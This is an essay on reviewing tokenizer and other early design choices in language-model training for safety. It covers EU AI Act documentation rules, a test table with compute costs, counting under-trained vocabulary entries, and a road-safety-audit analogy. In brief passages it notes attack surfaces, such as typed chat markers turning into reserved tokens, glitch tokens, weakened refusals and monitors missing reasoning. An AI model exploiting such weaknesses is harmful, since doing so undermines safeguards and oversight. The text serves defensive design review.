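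An early design review would need laboratories to hold a large training run until small ones look safe. OpenAI applied this idea to reinforcement learning, but the tokenizer vocabulary it was using was already more than two years old. OpenAI comes closest to addressing an earlier stage in the Astra card, which attributes some of the model's better alignment to the composition of its pre-training data. Anthropic runs its published tests on the final version of a model by default, though outside evaluators also see other versions. Any of these companies may review tokenizers privately, but none has published such a review.

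### What the EU makes developers write down

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, which under *Annex XI* must include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's July 2026 amendments left this wording unchanged. The annex doesn't name the tokenizer. Leaving it out would be odd, but the developer initially decides whether it counts as a key design choice.

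Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which comes with a form to fill in. These are the fields of the *Model Documentation Form* that bear on early choices:

| Field | Suggested length | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | 20 words | EU AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model |
| Design specifications, with rationale | 100 words | AI Office, national authorities |
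| Training process, with key design choices | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| How and why the developer made key choices in training | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Data curation | 300 words | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model |
| Maximum input size | None given | AI Office, companies building on the model |

The form mentions tokenizing only once, as an example of how a developer might normalize its data, and the developer only has to describe what it did in that field. So a company that builds a product on the model learns how much text the model can take as input, but the form doesn't require the developer to explain its choice of vocabulary.

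Authorities receive their part of the technical documentation only if the AI Office requests it, stating a legal basis and a purpose, and they must keep it confidential. The public receives a summary of the training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content* for GPT-6 Astra gives some of this information in very broad ranges, such as "more than 1 million hours" of audio. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, developers of openly licensed models don't have to provide the technical documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, a category for the most capable models.

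The documentation duty also applies late. According to Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*, an unofficial copy of the full text, the documentation must exist when the developer places the model on the market, and the developer must keep old versions for ten years after that. For models with systemic risk, the safety chapter calls for mitigations "along the entire model lifecycle". *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), another copy, adds that developers should consider other software into which the model may be integrated, which seems to cover a harness that compacts conversations. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies must run the full risk process at major deployment decisions. A developer could therefore meet the documentation duty by explaining a tokenizer afterwards, even if nobody tested it for safety beforehand. Still, developers who know they will have to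 document their reasons have some incentive to think about them when making the choice.

### Designing the tokenizer and the model together

Alqahtani and colleagues propose that developers design the tokenizer and the model together. Developers would build a tokenizer, look at how a model behaves with it, revise it, and repeat until the results settle. Alqahtani and colleagues don't propose that the network learn its own tokens during training, which they think risks making training unstable.

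Their running example is a medical model for English and Spanish notes that must run on a clinic's own devices. The developers first write down the languages, tasks and limits on memory and speed. They then compare existing tokenizers, such as those of GPT-2 and Llama, on medical abstracts and decide whether to reuse one, adapt one or build a new one. If they build one, they collect medical text in both languages, set rules for things like hyphenated gene names, and train a vocabulary of 60,000 entries on 25 GB of that text. If tests show that the tokenizer splits "MRI" and "ICU", they fix the problem and test again. Finally, they publish the tokenizer with its known limitations and the reasons for its design.

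Laboratories can still reuse a tokenizer under this process, but they treat that choice as a "default hypothesis to be tested". Many of the tests take little compute. For example, laboratories can count tokens per character in each language, or search for under-trained vocabulary entries, on finished models without any further training. The proposal also covers security by including special tokens and look-alike characters in adversarial testing.

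Alqahtani and colleagues present no experiments and describe their claims as hypotheses. They also acknowledge that there are no standard small-scale tests that reliably predict how a tokenizer will perform in a large model. Their five dimensions of tokenizer quality include robustness to noise and how well the model uses its embeddings, but not whether the finished model still refuses harmful requests, so a laboratory reviewing a tokenizer for safety would have to add that.

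### A possible review

| Choice | Test | Stage | Rough cost | What would justify a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Count every entry in the real training data | Before pre-training, and again if the data changes | Very little, since the data has to be tokenized anyway | An ordinary entry occurs fewer than 1,000 times |
| Leftover fragments | Stop the tokenizer from returning unused fragments, then count again | Before pre-training | Days of engineering | The fragment is rare as a token, and its pieces are common |
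| Languages | Compare token counts on translations of the same text | Before pre-training | Minutes on one computer | A supported language needs over twice the tokens of English, and another vocabulary does much better |
| Tokenizer type, tied matrices | Train small models that differ in one choice, with the same post-training, and compare refusals | Before pre-training | About 400 H100-hours per model | The gap is larger than the gap between random starting points |
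| Looped layers | Calculate the serial depth, and test monitors on small models | Before pre-training | Minutes, plus the small models | Monitors miss clearly more for a small gain in ability |
| Special tokens | Type every marker into a user message and a tool result | Before post-training, and at each software release | Minutes | Any typed marker becomes a reserved token |
| Compaction | Give an arbitrary rule, compact several times, then make a conflicting request | Before release, in the customers' harness | Hours | More violations than in the full conversation |

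(A synthesis of the published evidence, not an existing standard. The limits are judgments that a laboratory should adjust.)

Training the small models is the only part of the review that needs much compute. It takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the size used in TokSuite, needs about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would finish in a little over 400 hours, or somewhat more with a large output matrix. Fourteen such models would take about 5,800 hours, which is 0.3% of the 2.1 million hours that OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b.

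Nobody seems to have run this experiment to see how tokenizers affect refusals, but Tice and colleagues ran a similar one on training data for *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. Adding more text in which AI systems behave well made the models better aligned, and the improvement persisted through post-training. So researchers can change one thing before pre-training and measure its effect on safety after post-training.

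A test like this needs enough requests, because even with 500 harmful requests and refusal rates of about 90%, chance alone can produce a gap of almost 4 percentage points between two models. It also needs repeated training runs, since two models that differ only in their random starting weights won't refuse exactly the same requests.

### Counting a vocabulary of 248,320 entries

The first row of the table takes the least effort and addresses the fault with the clearest origin. For example, a laboratory might plan to train on 10 trillion tokens with a vocabulary of 248,320 entries, the size of Qwen's recent ones.

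Counting how often each vocabulary entry appears in the training data is simple. Each machine that tokenizes part of the data keeps a list of 248,320 counters, one per entry, and adds one to an entry's counter whenever it produces that entry. At eight bytes per counter, the list takes up about 2 MB. The laboratory has to run the count on the final data, after all filtering, and then add the lists together.

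It's tempting to count only a sample, but a sample can't distinguish a rare entry from a missing one. If an entry makes up a share *q* of all tokens, the chance that it never appears in a random sample of *n* tokens is about *e*<sup>−*qn*</sup>. That chance is still 5% when *qn* = 3. With a sample of a billion tokens, *q* could then be 3 in a billion, and the entry would occur 30,000 times in the full data. (The real uncertainty is greater, because a rare string often appears many times in one document and nowhere else.)

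The limit of 1,000 occurrences is a guess, but any entry below it is unusually rare. If the vocabulary followed Zipf's law, even the last entry would occur about 3 million times in 10 trillion tokens, which is at least 3,000 times as often as an entry below the limit. A laboratory with an older model could set a better limit by comparing that model's counts with its failures on a repetition test and finding the count at which failures become rare.

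Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary as under-trained, which here would be about 250 to 2,500 entries. Suppose the count finds 2,000 entries below the limit. They call for different treatment, and the numbers in this breakdown are invented:

| Kind of entry | Number | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved markers and placeholders | 300 | Keep them, and make sure typed text can't produce them |
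| Single bytes and parts of characters | 200 | Keep them, because rare characters need them |
| Fragments of longer entries | 900 | Split them wherever they would appear alone |
| Usernames, log text and slogans | 400 | Remove them |
| Words from a language that the filters mostly removed | 200 | Restore some of the text, or remove them |

Fragments need the most care, since deleting the merge rule for "rastructure" would also stop the tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure". The laboratory can instead keep the rule as an intermediate step and split "rastructure" again if it remains after all the merges. Doing this before training has an advantage over changing a finished model, because the model learns the smaller pieces in that position from the start.

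That leaves up to 1,500 free places in the list. The laboratory can fill them with the next most frequent merges, perhaps from languages that need more entries, but it then has to count again because some of the new entries may be rare too. Leaving all 1,500 places empty would save only 8.6 million parameters across both matrices in a model with vectors of 2,880 numbers, such as gpt-oss.

The count wouldn't catch every vocabulary entry a developer might regret. The spam phrases in o200k that GPT-5 translates reliably might well have passed, so someone would also have to read the entries. Reading the 100 longest in each of 20 scripts would mean reading 2,000 entries and finding people who know the languages.

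### What a laboratory can still change later

Laboratories can repair some vocabulary faults in a finished model. GlitchPatch replaces faulty tokens in the input after a search that takes about two hours or less. *LiteToken* (2026) removes leftover fragments without retraining the tokenizer or the model, whereas Lian and colleagues (2024) dealt with them while training a new tokenizer. Tang and colleagues ended up with more glitch tokens after deleting merge rules, so a laboratory should check the result of a repair on its own model.

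Replacing the whole tokenizer is harder, because every new entry needs a vector. A simple method is to start each new entry with the average of the vectors for the pieces the old tokenizer would split it into. Developers often then train only the new vectors before they train the rest of the network. Alqahtani and colleagues find little evidence on which starting values work best. They also cite results in which adding 5,000 to 10,000 chosen entries worked better than a much larger expansion.

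Newer methods do more of the work in advance. In *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (2024), Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić trained a second network that takes a new tokenizer as input and predicts the vectors for its entries. The converted models came close to the originals' performance, and further training on less than a billion tokens quickly closed the remaining gap. For a model with 7 billion parameters, training on a billion tokens would take about 30 H100-hours by the arithmetic above, excluding the compute used to train the second network. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* instead trains the converted model to reproduce the original's attention patterns, and recovers a large part of the original's performance within a few GPU-hours.

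An existing model can even be converted to use bytes instead of subword tokens. The Bolmo models are OLMo models converted this way, using less than 1% of the tokens in a typical pre-training run. They did better than the originals on tasks that involve individual characters and came close to them on most others. If the same share held for a model that took as much compute to train as gpt-oss-120b, conversion would take up to 21,000 H100-hours, which a large company can easily afford.

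The evidence on safety is much thinner. These works measure general ability, and none seems to compare refusals before and after the conversion. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model even on harmless examples can weaken its refusals. Conversion might do the same, since it changes the vectors through which every request enters the network. A laboratory that converts a model should therefore repeat all its safety tests in every supported language, and then retest any classifier that shares the old vocabulary.

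### Is it worth doing early?

Since these conversions have become fairly cheap, a laboratory might reasonably prefer to wait and repair what turns out to be broken. Let *C* be the cost of a test, *R* the cost of the later repair, and *p* the chance that the test finds a fault and so avoids the repair. If a change before training costs next to nothing, the test pays for itself when

*p* · *R* > *C*

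If a repair takes 21,000 H100-hours, comparing fourteen small models (5,800 hours) is worth doing only if it has at least a 28% chance of avoiding the repair. Comparing two models (about 830 hours) needs a 4% chance. On computing time alone, the larger comparison is hard for a single company to justify, but the smaller one probably makes sense. Counting tokens and typing markers take so little time that almost any chance of finding a fault justifies them.

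The formula leaves out what happens between release and repair. GPT-2's glitch tokens were in use for almost four years before anyone described them. The formula also works only if somebody notices the fault, which is doubtful when the fault is weaker refusals in a language that nobody at the company speaks. But waiting is reasonable for compaction and chat templates, because developers can change both quickly and a test before each release is early enough.

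Results from the small models also may not carry over to large ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that Tice and colleagues and other earlier work hadn't tested whether the effects hold in frontier models, survive their reasoning training, or matter in realistic work as an agent. A refusal test on models with a billion parameters would leave the same questions open. Llama 3.1's 70B model fails on far fewer vocabulary entries than the 8B model, so size matters for some of these faults. A laboratory can train its small models in two or three sizes and distrust any difference that shrinks as model size increases. This doubt affects only the two rows of the table that rely on small models. An entry missing from the training data is missing whatever the size of the model, and whether a typed marker becomes a reserved token depends on the tokenizer's software.

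A list of tests also can't include faults that nobody has thought of. No review in 2019 would have looked for glitch tokens. OpenAI had a similar experience in 2026, when limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed failures that its existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. Adding tests after each incident seems right for design reviews too. Such a review would still have been useful in recent years, because most of the faults it would cover were public by the time laboratories made their next choice. The spam phrases in o200k, for example, appeared more than a year after Rumbelow and Watkins published their findings.

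Laboratories can also prepare for unknown faults by reserving a few hundred unused entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary. They can then add a marker for a new role later without changing the vocabulary's size. The reserved entries are untrained until then, so the tokenizer must never produce them from ordinary text.

Companies may worry that publishing a review would help attackers and competitors, and for some of the contents this is a fair concern. Attackers could try the listed under-trained entries against the model, and competitors could use exact token counts to learn a lot about the training data, which Zhang and colleagues were already trying to infer from the order of the vocabulary. But a laboratory can do the review without publishing it, or publish only the method, the number of entries below the limit and what it did about them. Secrecy also gives limited protection, since outsiders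 found faulty entries in GPT-4 and GPT-5 without any such list. In the EU, the authorities that can request the reasons for a design must keep them confidential.

### Evidence from road design

Road engineering has some data on whether early review prevents harm. In a road safety audit, a team that didn't design the road checks the plans for hazards, such as a junction that drivers will see too late. This ideally happens at several stages before construction, and the road's owner has to answer each finding in writing. Moving a junction on a drawing costs far less than moving it after the road is built.

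The US Federal Highway Administration's 2006 guidelines for these audits cite a comparison from the English county of Surrey, with 19 audited road projects and 19 projects without an audit:

| | Crashes with injuries or deaths per year, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited projects | 2.08 | 0.83 | −60% |
| Projects without an audit | 2.60 | 2.34 | −10% |

(Averages per site.)

This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody assigned the audits at random, so the audited projects may have differed in other ways, and 38 sites is a small sample when each has only two or three such crashes a year. Road engineers also have better data than AI laboratories. Police record where serious crashes happen, but no one keeps a comparable record of harmful answers that a different tokenizer would have prevented.

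Laboratories could most easily copy the procedure's separation of roles. The engineers who pick a vocabulary mostly want to save tokens, and they may have spent months on it. Someone from outside the pre-training team could run the tests, and the team would have to respond to each finding in writing before the main run starts. Those responses would also supply most of the reasons requested on the EU's form.
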